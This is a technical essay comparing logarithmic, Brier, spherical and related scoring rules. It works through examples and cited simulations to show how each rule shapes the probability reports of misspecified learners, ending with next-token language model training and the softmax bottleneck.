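The gap between the rules shrinks quickly as the available reports get closer together, except near 0% and 100%. A learner that rounds to multiples of five, as language models often do, gives much the same reports under all three rules when the truth is between 5% and 10%. Below 5% the rules differ, because the log learner never reports 0% for anything that could happen, while the Brier learner reports 0% whenever the true chance is below 2.5%.

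### Errors toward certainty and toward doubt

Machete proves a general version of the 90% example. Let the true probability p of the likelier outcome be above 50%, and compare an overconfident report of p + γ with an underconfident report of p − γ, where γ is smaller than the probability of the rarer outcome. The underconfident report has the better expected score under the log rule, the overconfident report has the better expected score under the spherical rule, and the two have the same expected score under the Brier rule.

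The weight function gives a short proof. The report p + γ costs more than p − γ by

∫ t [w(p + t) − w(p − t)] dt, taken from t = 0 to t = γ.

Since p is above 50%, p + t is always further from 50% than p − t. The bracket is therefore positive for the log rule, zero for the Brier rule and negative for the spherical rule. The same argument covers any rule whose weight is symmetric and either rises or falls steadily toward the ends. If p is exactly 50%, the two reports tie under all three rules.

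When two reports are wrong in the same direction, every strictly proper rule gives the better score to the closer one. Machete shows that when the errors are in opposite directions, the log rule sometimes gives the worse score to the smaller error. If the true chance is 90%, understating it by 5 percentage points lowers the expected score as much as overstating it by 3.8 points under the log rule, 5 under the Brier rule and 5.5 under the spherical rule. An overstatement of 4 points therefore scores better than an understatement of 5 under the Brier rule, but worse under the log rule.

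Machete therefore recommends the spherical rule for inflation forecasts, because overstating the chance of extreme inflation can cause panic buying. Machete also gives a reason to prefer the log rule for drought forecasts in Britain, where understating the chance of a drought can lead to water shortages. The drought advice is better supported than the inflation advice, because the spherical weight is nearly flat for probabilities close to zero. If the true chance is 2%, reporting 1% loses twice as much expected score as reporting 3% under the log rule. Under the spherical rule, reporting 3% loses only about 4% more than reporting 1%. For rare events, the spherical rule is close to the Brier rule, and neither does much to discourage overstatement.

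Machete's result compares two errors on a single question, so it does not imply that a log-trained learner's reports are always the least certain. In the pump example, the log learner reports 34% for a single pump and the spherical learner reports 42%, so the log learner is more certain about an event whose true probability is 50%. The log rule weights errors near zero heavily, so it strongly penalizes overstating the 1% chance that both pumps fail, and the learner can reduce that error only by lowering both reports.

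### Four simulated worlds

Elliott and colleagues tested how much the scoring rule matters when a learner uses a one-parameter formula of the wrong form. Their learner takes a number x and reports F(θx), where F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function and θ is the fitted slope. They simulated four settings, each with a different true probability or a different range of x, and fitted θ to a million cases in each. With that much data, differences between the slopes come almost entirely from the rules.

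| World | True probability | Range of x | Log slope | Brier slope | Spherical slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F(−0.5x + 0.2x³) | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 2 | F(−0.5x + 0.2x²) | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| 3 | F(−0.5x + 0.2x³) | −1 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 4 | F(√x) | 0 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

World 1 illustrates their theorem about when the choice of rule doesn't matter. The theorem requires three symmetries. The true chance at −x must be one minus the true chance at x, the model's predicted chances must follow the same pattern, and x and −x must be equally common. The model's weighted over- and underestimates must also cancel on each side of zero, but the best logistic fit under the log rule always meets this condition when the three symmetries hold. World 2 breaks the symmetry of the truth, world 3 breaks the symmetry of x, and world 4 breaks both.

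The theorem compares the log rule only with an asymmetric rule whose weight is 1/c. When x and −x are mirror images, the two cases affect the fit through the sum w(c) + w(1 − c). For the asymmetric rule this sum is 1/c + 1/(1 − c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which has the same shape as the log weight, so the log and asymmetric rules agree. The Brier sum is constant, so the Brier rule can disagree with them even when every symmetry holds. For example, let x be −3, −1, 1 or 3, all equally common, with true chances of 5%, 50%, 50% and 95%. The best slope is 0.71 under the log rule and 0.60 under the Brier rule. The three rules nearly agree in world 1 because all the fitted reports there lie between 37% and 63%, where the weight functions are too similar to make much difference.

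In world 2, the three symmetric rules still agree to two decimal places. The rule with weight 1/c gives a slope of −0.33, however, and its mirror image, with weight 1/(1 − c), gives −0.64. In worlds 3 and 4 the symmetric rules disagree too, and in opposite directions. The log rule gives the steepest slope in world 3, and therefore the most certain reports, but the shallowest slope in world 4. The fitted slopes imply these probabilities:

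| Case | Truth | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 3, x = 1 | 42.6% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| World 3, x = 4 | 99.998% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| World 4, x = 2 | 80.4% | 70.3% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| World 4, x = 10 | 95.94% | 98.66% | 99.67% | 99.85% |

In both worlds, the log learner is closest to the truth at the largest x, where the outcome is most predictable, and the spherical learner is closest at smaller x, where the outcome is less certain. This pattern fits the two weight functions. In world 3 the outcome becomes almost certain as x grows, so accuracy at large x requires a steep slope. In world 4 the truth levels off, and a steep slope would overshoot it.

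The overshoot is serious for anyone who cares about the rarer outcome in world 4. At x = 10, that outcome's true chance is 4.1%, but the log learner reports 1.3%, the Brier learner 0.33% and the spherical learner 0.15%. All three are too certain, the log learner by a factor of three and the spherical learner by a factor of 27. Someone who takes precautions against the rarer outcome when its chance is above 1% would rightly take them if they relied on the log learner's report, but would wrongly skip them if they relied on either of the others.

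Elliott and colleagues also measured how often switching from log-trained reports to reports trained under another rule would change a person's decision. In world 1 it never did. In world 2, only the asymmetric rules changed decisions, in 5% of cases at a threshold of 60% and 12% at a threshold of 70%. Among the symmetric rules, the largest differences were 15% of cases in world 3 and 17.5% in world 4. The fitted slopes show that both differences are between the log and spherical learners, at thresholds of 80% in world 3 and 90% in world 4. At those thresholds, the log and Brier learners lead to different decisions in about 8% and 13% of cases.

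These percentages depend on four invented worlds and a learner with a single parameter, so they don't indicate how large the effect is elsewhere. But they show that changing only which of three standard rules is used can have an effect large enough to matter. In the published version of the study, Elliott and colleagues conclude that choosing a rule typically favours some decision makers over others.

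### How the output function changes the fit

Most learners do not adjust a probability directly. They compute a number t from their inputs, and an output function such as the logistic turns t into a report q. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call the combination of a proper rule and an output function a composite loss. By the slope formula, a parameter θ is at its best setting only if

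E[(q − p) w(q) · dq/dθ] = 0,

where E is the average over all the cases the learner meets. Each case contributes its error, multiplied by the rule's weight at the report and by how far the report moves when θ changes. The last factor comes from the output function, so the weight function alone does not determine how strongly a case pulls on a parameter.

With a logistic output and t = θx, dq/dθ = q(1 − q)x. The log score's weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), so the q(1 − q) factors cancel and the condition becomes E[(q − p)x] = 0. If the learner has a constant term (an input that always equals 1), its average report equals the average true probability. If it also has a yes-or-no input, such as whether a borrower owns a home, the averages match among homeowners and among everyone else. These equalities hold even if the model's form is wrong.

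Under the Brier rule a factor of q(1 − q) remains, and cases with reports near 50% count more. Suppose half of all loans have a 2% chance of default and half a 50% chance. The learner computes t = b for the safe loans and t = b + 2 for the risky ones. It can adjust only b, and the gap of 2 is too small. Its best reports are:

| | Safe loans | Risky loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2% | 50% | 26% |
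| Logarithmic | 9.2% | 42.8% | 26.0% |
| Brier | 10.6% | 46.7% | 28.7% |
| Spherical | 11.2% | 48.2% | 29.7% |

A bank that used these reports to predict its total losses would get the right figure from the log learner. The Brier learner would overstate the number of defaults by about a tenth, although it is more accurate about the risky loans.

Rules other than the log rule can preserve averages. Buja and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule has a matching output function, unique up to shifting and rescaling its input t, whose slope cancels the rule's weight. For the Brier rule this function is a straight line, so a learner with a linear output and a constant term preserves averages, but it may report probabilities below 0 or above 1.

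The same cancellation explains why, with a logistic output, the Brier penalty is almost flat where a learner is confidently wrong and the log penalty is not. For a single case with outcome y, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, the penalty's slope in t is then (q − y)w(q)q(1 − q). Under the log rule this is q − y, so the correction grows with the error. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) shows that, for a broad class of losses, the slope is the log rule's slope multiplied by a factor that is the same for t and −t. For the Brier rule the factor is 2q(1 − q), which approaches 0 as q approaches 0 or 1. The spherical factor does too, and near those extremes it is about half the Brier factor.

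The weak correction can leave training stuck, but it helps when a case is mislabelled, because one such case can pull a log-trained model a long way. Buja and colleagues also show that keeping the loss convex, which rules out false optima, tightly limits how far weight can be moved away from the ends. They study rules with weights of the form c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). With a logistic output, these are convex only if α and β both lie between −1 and 0. The log rule (α = β = 0) is at the edge of this range, and the Brier rule (α = β = 1) is well outside it.

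Elliott and colleagues also refitted their learner repeatedly on smaller samples of 120 cases and recorded the range that contained the middle 80% of the fitted slopes. In world 4 this range was 0.23 wide under the log rule, 0.83 under the Brier rule and 1.58 under the spherical rule. Once the slope is steep, most reports in world 4 are close to 100%, and making it steeper hardly changes the Brier or spherical penalty. This flat penalty probably explains why the slopes varied more under those two rules.

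The simulations also tested whether someone who will be graded under a particular rule should train under that rule or under the log rule. In world 3, training under the Brier rule gave a better Brier score than training under the log rule in 75% of runs, and training under the spherical rule gave a better spherical score in 82%. In world 4 the figures were 47% and 52%, so the noisier slopes cancelled out most of the advantage of training under the grading rule.

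## Many outcomes: spreading probability or concentrating it

On a yes-or-no question, a report can only be too high or too low, but with more outcomes, a learner that cannot express the true probabilities has to be wrong about some outcomes to be right about others. When most cases form one large group and a few lie far away, log loss spreads probability over everything that might happen, while the Brier and spherical rules concentrate it on whatever is likeliest. This is commonly said to hold in general, and Machete reached a similar conclusion about the log and spherical rules but found the Brier rule indifferent. The pattern fails in some other simple situations.

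### Why the log rule cannot ignore an outcome

Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, and the learner can express only two reports: (50%, 50%, 0%) or a third for each. Under the log rule, the first report has an infinite expected penalty, because the penalty is infinite when the third outcome occurs, which happens 1% of the time. The log learner therefore reports thirds, giving the rare outcome about 33 times its true probability. Under the Brier rule, the first report has a divergence of 0.00015 and the second 0.157, about a thousand times as much. A learner scored by the Brier or spherical rule therefore chooses the first report, which nearly everyone would call the better one.

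A report can come close to zero without reaching it. If an event has true probability p and the report gives it ε, the log divergence is at least

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

For an event with a 10% chance, each tenfold cut in ε adds about 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23 to this bound. The bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, so at some point a report that gives the event more probability has a lower expected penalty, even if it is less accurate elsewhere. Such reports are mass-covering, meaning that they give some probability to every region where the true distribution does. The Brier and spherical penalties are bounded, so they don't create this incentive.

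Forecasters disagree about whether the infinite penalty is desirable, and *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) describes both sides. Supporters think it makes forecasters consider every possible event carefully, however unlikely. Opponents say it makes them invent tiny probabilities, which can be arbitrary, just to avoid an infinite loss.

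### Why log training matches averages

Many standard models are exponential families, whose reports have the form

q(x) = h(x) e^(θT(x) − A(θ)).

Here T(x) is a quantity computed from the outcome, θ is the parameter the learner adjusts, h(x) is a fixed function, and A(θ) is the number that makes the total probability equal one. E_p is an average under the truth, and E_q is an average under the report.

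1. The expected log penalty is A(θ) − θE_p[T] − E_p[ln h].
2. At the best setting its slope in θ is zero, so A′(θ) = E_p[T].
3. The total probability is one at every θ, so its slope in θ is also zero. Working out that slope gives E_q[T] − A′(θ) = 0.
4. Together these give E_q[T] = E_p[T].

The log learner's report therefore has the same average T as the truth, however badly the family fits in other ways. A normal curve has two such quantities, x and x², so a log-trained normal curve has the true mean and variance. A Poisson model has only the count, so it gets the average count right but may get the variance badly wrong. The logistic learner in the loan example preserved average default rates for the same reason.

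For the Brier rule, the same calculation gives

Σ (q(x) − p(x)) q(x) (T(x) − E_q[T]) = 0.

The extra factor q(x) weights the error on each outcome by that outcome's reported probability. Errors on outcomes the learner already assigns low probability therefore have little effect on the fit, which can keep those probabilities low.

### Two parts that fail together

A machine has a part and a backup. Each fails 10% of the time, and both fail together 5% of the time, perhaps because a power surge can destroy both. The learner can only report distributions in which the two fail independently at the same rate r. It therefore assigns probability r² to both failing, r(1 − r) to each way that exactly one fails, and (1 − r)² to neither failing.

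Independent failures with a shared rate form an exponential family in which T is the number of failures. The log learner matches the report's average of T, which is 2r, to the true average of 0.2, so it reports r = 10%. In the earlier pump example, it missed the single-pump rate because it answered separate questions about one pump and about both, whereas here it receives a single penalty for the whole outcome.

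The Brier rule requires minimising the sum of squared errors over the four outcomes. Setting the slope to zero gives

20r³ − 30r² + 16r − 1 = 0,

whose only real solution is r = 7.2%.

The spherical answer comes from linear algebra. Put the true probabilities in a table M, with rows for the part (failed, working) and columns for the backup:

| | Backup failed | Backup working |
|---|---|---|
| Part failed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
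| Part working | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Let u be the vector (r, 1 − r). The learner's report is the table of products of u's entries, so its length is ‖u‖² and its overlap with the truth, Σ pᵢqᵢ, is uᵀMu. The expected spherical penalty is therefore −uᵀMu/‖u‖². This ratio depends only on the direction of u, and by a standard result it is lowest when u is an eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, λ. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 0.9λ + 0.04 = 0, and the larger root is λ = 0.853. The top row of Mu = λu then gives 0.05r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.853r, so r = 0.05/0.853 = 5.9%.

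| | Truth | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for one part | 10% | 10% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Both fail | 5% | 1.0% | 0.51% | 0.34% |
| Exactly one fails | 10% | 18% | 13% | 11% |
| Neither fails | 85% | 81% | 86% | 89% |

Three of the results fit the saying. The log learner's estimate is the closest for double failures, though it is still too low by a factor of five, an error that hurts anyone relying on the backup. Its estimate is the worst for exactly one failure, and the Brier learner's is the closest for days when nothing fails.

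In a more extreme case, the parts always fail together, 10% of the time. M then has 0.1 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its leading eigenvector is (0, 1), which keeps only the larger entry, the case where everything works, so the spherical learner reports that nothing ever fails. The Brier learner reports a 0.13% chance of a double failure, and the log learner still reports 1.0%.

If each part still fails 10% of the time but the two never fail together, the best rates become 10% under the log rule, 10.7% under the Brier rule and 11.0% under the spherical rule. The reported chances of a double failure are then 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%, while the true chance is zero. The log learner is again the closest, this time because its figure is the lowest. It keeps the single-part rate at 10% however the parts depend on each other, which fixes its double-failure figure at 1%, so it does not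 simply exaggerate rare events.

### A different method that does seek single peaks

Part of the saying's appeal may come from fitting by reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which resembles scoring but isn't. The log rule's divergence is Σ p ln(p/q), an average over the true distribution p. Swapping p with the report q gives the reverse divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), an average over the report. It is infinite if the report gives any probability to something impossible, but it penalizes leaving out something possible only lightly. Minimizing it therefore tends to fit one peak of the true distribution and ignore the others.

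No proper scoring rule induces the reverse divergence. A learner can estimate an expected penalty from outcomes alone, but the reverse divergence contains ln p, so calculating it requires knowing each outcome's true probability. People use it when they have a formula for p that is too awkward to work with directly, as often happens in Bayesian statistics.

When the parts never fail together, any r above zero gives some probability to an impossible double failure, which makes the reverse divergence infinite. The report that minimizes it is therefore r = 0, which says that nothing ever fails, even though something fails 20% of the time. The best report under each of the three scoring rules gives about 1% to the double failure so that it can also give probability to the single failures that do happen.

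### One curve for two groups

Suppose 90% of measurements follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10% follow a normal curve with mean 10 and the same standard deviation. The learner can report only one normal curve.

Under the log rule, the report has the true mean and variance. The mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The variance is 1 within each group plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9 between them, so the standard deviation is √10 ≈ 3.16.

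Under the other two rules, the learner ignores the small group. A narrow curve near zero has almost no overlap with measurements near 10, so the expected spherical penalty is very nearly −0.9 ∫ g(y)q(y) dy / ‖q‖, where g is the main group's curve. The factor 0.9 doesn't affect which report is best, so the learner reports g itself, with mean 0 and deviation 1. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is the one closest to 0.9g. That curve has an area of 0.9, but the report must have an area of one, so the best report is a little wider than g, with a mean of about 0 and a deviation of 1.08.

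| | Truth | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, deviation | 1, 3.16 | 1, 3.16 | 0, 1.08 | 0, 1 |
| P(X above 8) | 9.8% | 1.3% | essentially 0 | essentially 0 |
| P(X between −2 and 2) | 86% | 45% | 94% | 95% |
| P(X between 3 and 7) | 0.1% | 23% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Every normal curve has some density everywhere, so none of these reports contains a zero, but the log rule still penalizes the narrow ones. The spherical learner's average log penalty is 6.4, against 2.6 for the log learner, and most of the 6.4 comes from the tenth of cases near 10. To cover those cases, the log learner puts almost a quarter of its probability in a gap that contains about one case in 700 (last row). Covering a region also doesn't guarantee accuracy there, since the log learner's probability for X above 8 is about seven times too low.

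### Where the saying fails

When the two groups are equal in size, with unit-width peaks at −3 and 3, the best normal curve is centered at zero under all three rules. Its standard deviation is 3.16 under the log rule, about 4.1 under the quadratic rule and about 4.25 under the spherical rule. The quadratic and spherical rules, which supposedly concentrate probability, therefore spread it more widely here than the log rule does. Outcomes beyond 6 in either direction have a true chance of 0.1%, but the log learner gives them 6%, the quadratic learner 14% and the spherical learner 16%.

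Among normal curves centred at zero, the one with a deviation of 3 is highest at −3 and 3. The log learner reports a deviation slightly above 3 because the peaks have some width. The quadratic and spherical learners report a wider curve because their penalties also depend on ∫ q(y)² dy, the term that makes these rules proper. This term is large for tall, narrow curves. Flattening the curve beyond a deviation of 3 lowers the term and takes away only a little height at the peaks.

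Moving the peaks apart eventually makes the middle a bad place to be:

| Peaks at | Logarithmic deviation | Quadratic deviation | Spherical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 3.16 | 4.1 | 4.25 |
| ±4 | 4.12 | 5.5 | 1, on one peak |
| ±7 | 7.07 | 2.0, on one peak | 1, on one peak |

The spherical report jumps to a single peak when the peaks reach about ±3.36, and its deviation drops from 4.75 to 1. The quadratic report makes the same jump at about ±6.4. The log report never jumps, because the true mean stays at zero.

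After the jump there are two equally good reports, one for each peak, so two identical learners trained under the spherical rule can report different peaks. With the peaks at ±4, one learner would give a 99.997% chance that the next measurement is positive and the other 0.003%, when the true probability is 50%. Both would look confident, and comparing them is one of the few ways to notice the problem without fresh data.

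Training can settle on a single peak even when a wider curve would be the better report. Notsu, Komori and Eguchi (2013), in *Spontaneous Clustering via Minimum γ-divergence*, studied a family of fits, indexed by γ, that includes maximum likelihood at γ = 0 and the spherical rule at γ = 1. If the reported curve has a fixed width of 1 and the data come from two equal groups with centres 2ν apart and standard deviation σ, the loss has two separate minima exactly when ν² > σ² + 1/γ. For the spherical rule and groups with σ = 1, the centres must lie beyond about ±1.41. With a free width and centres at ±3, a wide curve covering both groups is the best spherical report, but a curve on either peak is still a local optimum where training can stop. Notsu and colleagues use these minima to count clusters without specifying the number in advance. They start the fit from many points and treat each minimum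 they find as the centre of a cluster. In 100 simulated samples from five well-separated groups, the method found five clusters in almost every run.

The reverse divergence differs from all three rules at ±3, where it is already lowest for a curve that covers a single peak. Its value for that curve is about 0.69, against 0.84 for the best curve centred at zero.

### Too wide or too narrow

The saying also fails when the truth has one peak and the report has the right centre. Buchweitz and colleagues compare a forecast stretched by some factor with one shrunk by the same factor. For a standard normal truth and a factor of two, the divergences are:

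| Report | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the true deviation | 0.318 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Half the true deviation | 0.807 | 0.133 | 0.056 |

They prove that the quadratic rule gives a stretched forecast a better score than one narrowed by the same factor, whatever the shape of the distribution, and that the spherical rule always scores the two equally. The proof for the quadratic rule uses two properties of its divergence, ∫ (q − p)². The divergence stays the same when the report and the truth swap places, and stretching both curves by a factor σ divides it by σ. So the divergence of a report that is too wide by a factor σ is 1/σ times that of a report that is too narrow by the same factor. With σ = 2 this is half, as in the table.

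Under the log rule, neither forecast scores better for every distribution. The stretched forecast scores better for normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions, and the shrunk one scores better for the inverse gamma distribution. The two score equally for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

These results appear to conflict with Machete, who finds that the quadratic rule scores equal errors in opposite directions the same, because the two define equal errors differently. Machete's errors add or subtract the same amount, as on yes-or-no questions, and squaring removes the sign. Stretching and shrinking a curve by the same factor produces errors of different sizes. Halving its width doubles its height, while doubling its width only halves its height, so the narrow forecast differs more from the truth at the peak.

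Other popular rules have the opposite bias. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), common in weather forecasting, compares the forecast's cumulative probabilities with the outcome and always favours the shrunk forecast over the stretched one. Buchweitz and colleagues looked for the effect in forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and of retail sales. As the rules' biases would predict, teams with unusually flat forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the log rule as under CRPS, and teams with unusually sharp forecasts generally ranked at least as high under CRPS as under the log rule.

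### Between the log and quadratic rules

The log and quadratic rules are two members of one family. Basu and colleagues introduced its divergence, the density power divergence, in 1998, and *Analysis of the rSVDdpd Algorithm* (2023) gives the formula for a report q and a truth p:

∫ [q^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) q^α p + (1/α) p^(1+α)] dx.

At α = 1 this is ∫ (q − p)², the quadratic rule's divergence. As α approaches zero it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The corresponding penalty when x occurs is ∫ q(y)^(1+α) dy − (1 + 1/α) q(x)^α.

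Under the log rule, each case's influence on the parameters is the slope of ln q(x). The power rule multiplies this influence by q(x)^α, so a larger α gives relatively less weight to cases with low reported probability density. *Testing Composite Hypothesis based on the Density Power Divergence* (2014) gives this weighting as the reason the fit resists outliers. If the report is a standard normal curve, a case at 10 has a weight of e^(−50α) relative to a case at 0, which is only 0.7% even at α = 0.1.

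The weights depend on the report, so the fit can still change abruptly. In the example with 10% of cases near 10, the best curve at α = 0.1 has a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.6, which is wide enough to give the distant cases some density and therefore some influence. At α = 0.12, the best curve has a mean close to 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.05. A small increase in α can therefore make a learner switch from covering the small group to ignoring it, even when the scoring rule is still far from the quadratic rule.

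### When ignoring the small group is right

So far we have treated the 10% of cases near 10 as real. Suppose instead that a faulty sensor adds 10 to every tenth reading. The spherical learner's answer is then exactly right, while the fault triples the log learner's estimate of the spread. Most of the literature on these families treats such cases as contamination and aims to recover the distribution of the clean data.

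The factor 0.9 dropped out of the earlier spherical fit because the report barely overlapped with the distant group. *Robust and sparse Gaussian graphical modeling under cell-wise contamination* (2018) makes the same argument for the whole γ family. If the contamination lies where the model has almost no density, it only adds a constant to the loss, and the best parameters are close to those for clean data. Any amount of contamination biases the Kullback–Leibler fit. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) applies the idea to wrongly labelled cases, so that the learner does not have to estimate how often labels are wrong.

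*Robust Linear Mixed Models using Hierarchical Gamma-Divergence* (2024) notes that guaranteeing a smaller bias requires a stronger assumption that the clean and contaminated data are well separated. If the bad readings were at 2 instead of 10, they would blend into the main group, and no choice of γ would remove them cleanly.

Values that are too small can also distort the fit. *Unbiased Estimation Equation under f-Separable Bregman Distortion Measures* (2020) describes an example from Kuchibhotla and colleagues in which the learner fits an exponential distribution to positive numbers, and a single value such as 0.0001 makes the best fit completely wrong. This can happen because shrinking the scale of an exponential curve makes it arbitrarily tall near zero. When the data average 1 and the learner uses the spherical rule, which is chosen for its resistance to outliers, a curve fitted to that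 one value has an average score of about 61 divided by the number of cases, while the correct curve has an average score of about 0.71. In a sample of fewer than about 85 cases, the learner therefore scores best by fitting that one value and ignoring the rest.

Resistant fits are also somewhat less precise when the data are clean and the model is right. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) estimates two failure rates from a life test in which the stress on the devices increases partway through. Relative to maximum likelihood, the efficiency of the two estimates is 99.6% and 99.8% at α = 0.2, 96.6% and 98.2% at α = 0.6, and 91.6% and 95.6% at α = 1. The quadratic fit (α = 1) therefore needs about 5% to 9% more data for the same precision, which is a worthwhile trade if faulty readings are likely.

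No scoring rule can distinguish a faulty sensor from a real but rare event, because both produce the same data. Distinguishing them requires knowing where the data came from. Buja and colleagues also stress the difference between outliers and a wrong model. When the model is wrong, switching rules changes which fit counts as best but does not correct the model. Calling it "robustness" to ignore the 10% assumes that someone has already decided those cases do not matter.

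### Market returns and tail scores

Martin and colleagues tested how far a scoring rule can move a misspecified forecast toward the part of the distribution the rule rewards. They compared the log rule with CRPS and with censored versions of the log rule, which score the forecast's shape in one tail but only its total probability outside that tail. They did not use the Brier or spherical rules.

Their simulated returns had volatility that changed over time and shocks with heavy tails. The learner used a simpler volatility model with normal shocks. It began with 1,000 observations and was graded on the next 5,000. With very heavy tails (a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the log-trained forecast had an average penalty of 0.568 on the lowest tenth of returns, against 0.520 for a forecast trained on that tail. The tail-trained forecast was much worse elsewhere. Its penalty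 on the highest tenth was 0.960, against 0.574 for the log-trained forecast, and its ordinary log penalty was 2.752, against 2.335. When the true shocks were nearly normal, with 30 degrees of freedom, its advantage on the lower tail shrank to 0.001.

They then fixed the model's average return at zero and changed nothing else. The specialist's penalty on the lowest tenth rose to 0.565, close to the log learner's 0.568. A forecast trained on the opposite tail did slightly better than either, at 0.564. Without a free mean, the model could no longer shift toward the tail it was supposed to describe. The model was just as wrong about the shocks as before, but the choice of rule matters only if the learner also has a parameter that can move in the direction the rule rewards.

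On 3,560 days of S&P 500 returns between 2006 and 2020, training on the lowest tenth cut that tail's penalty from 0.475 to 0.403 for a crude model with constant volatility, from 0.359 to 0.337 for a standard model with changing volatility, and from 0.366 to 0.348 for a weighted mixture of three models. The crude model gained the most from a matching rule, as the simulations would suggest. But a matching rule did not always give the lowest penalty. The changing-volatility model had a log penalty of 1.566 when trained with the log rule, compared with 1.468 when trained to predict a single low quantile.

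### Choosing between two wrong models

In *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026) use the power family to choose between models that are all wrong. They fit each model under a given α, leaving out one case at a time, and score its prediction for the left-out case under the same α. With enough data and some technical conditions, this selects the model whose best report has the smallest divergence for that α. Fitting with one rule and comparing with another can select a model that is closest under neither.

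In the first test, 80% of the data come from a standard normal curve and 20% from a normal curve ten times as wide. One candidate is a normal curve with a free mean and a standard deviation fixed at 1. The other is a heavy-tailed t distribution whose centre is fixed at 3, so it misplaces most of the data. The test used 100 simulations at each of several sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. As the samples grew, the log rule selected the misplaced t distribution more often, while rules with the larger values of α selected the normal curve more often, even though α never exceeded 0.1. The wide 20% of the data is enough to explain this, since it accounts for 10.2 of the average log penalty of 11.3 for a standard normal report.

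In a second simulation, neither model is so obviously right. The data are counts that depend on three inputs and vary more than a Poisson model allows. One candidate has the right kind of variation but lacks an input, and the other is a Poisson model with all three inputs. As the sample grew, the log rule selected the Poisson model less often, while the rules with α = 0.2 and α = 0.4 selected it more often. Which candidate is better depends on whether the user needs to know the spread of the counts or how their average responds to the inputs.

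Choi and colleagues also compared temperature curves for the growth of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*, using 85 measurements between −0.39°C and 39.21°C. The log rule favoured a curve made of two straight lines over a smooth one by a total of 16.09 (standard error 7.70), but every larger α they tried reversed the ranking. The three most influential measurements made up 21% of the summed absolute differences between the models under the log rule, compared with 5.3% at α = 1. A lead of about two standard errors that depends this much on three points is weak evidence for either curve, and they sensibly recommend reporting the comparison over a range of α instead of searching for the best one.

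Their last example concerns the cuts and holes that shoe soles pick up with wear, which forensic examiners use to match prints. The data are 625 marks on five soles, from a synthetic version of a real database. Some models assume that marks appear only where the sole touches the ground, and give other places effectively zero probability. One mark breaks this assumption. Under the log rule, the models without the assumption score better, and that mark accounts for most of the difference between the two leading models. The models that make the assumption score better at every positive α tested, because they describe nearly all the other marks better.

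The same example partly contradicts the saying. Models that let the probability of a mark vary across the sole did better than models that did not, but their advantage shrank as α rose, and the fitted pattern became flatter. The term ∫ q^(1+α) penalizes uneven reports, which is also why it widened the normal curve between two peaks. So moving away from the log rule made these models more likely to give one location almost no probability, while spreading the remaining probability more evenly.

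## Evidence from language models trained under different rules

The learners so far had only one or two adjustable numbers, so we could calculate the best reports they could express. A language model has billions, and nobody can do that calculation for it, so the evidence has to come from training runs. Developers score a language model's probabilities in two settings. In pretraining, the model forecasts the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. In some later training, it forecasts whether its own answer is right, and it can also change how often its answers are right.

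### What a next-token model cannot express

The textbook limit is in the last layer. For each context, the model computes a list of d numbers, h. Every token v has its own list of d numbers, w_v, which is the same in all contexts. The token's score is w_v · h, and the model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, Z:

ln q(v) = w_v · h − ln Z.

These log-probabilities form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. Every row is a combination of the same d + 1 patterns, so the table has rank at most d + 1. Meta's Llama 3 8B has d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If the true table has rank above d + 1, no setting of the parameters reproduces it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They lowered the log loss of existing models by averaging several softmax outputs,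 which suggests that the limit had made those models' predictions somewhat worse.

A model with d = 1 shows how the scoring rule matters here. Let the tokens "up", "sideways" and "down" have w = 1, 0 and −1. The model can favour "up" or "down" by changing h, but "sideways" always comes out between them. After "The lift went", suppose the true probabilities are 70%, 1% and 29%. The best values of h give:

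| | Up | Sideways | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70% | 1% | 29% |
| Logarithmic | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| Brier | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Spherical | 92% | 7% | 0.6% |

The log learner would write "sideways" 29 times as often as it should. The spherical learner would write it much less often, but it would almost never write "down", which is a good continuation. A real model has thousands of dimensions and also learns the w lists, so its errors on any one token should be far smaller.

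Small errors still matter when a program samples text from the model. If the model gives bad continuations 0.1% of the probability at every step, 63% of thousand-token texts contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Log loss does little to prevent this. Putting 0.1% on impossible tokens adds 0.001 to the expected loss per step, while cutting a good token from its true 0.1% to one in a million adds 0.006. A model that must make one of these errors will therefore put probability on impossible tokens, which is the mass-covering behaviour described earlier. Under the Brier rule, both errors add about 0.000002 if the probability moves to or from a single dominant token, so the model has no reason to prefer the first error but also almost no reason to correct it.

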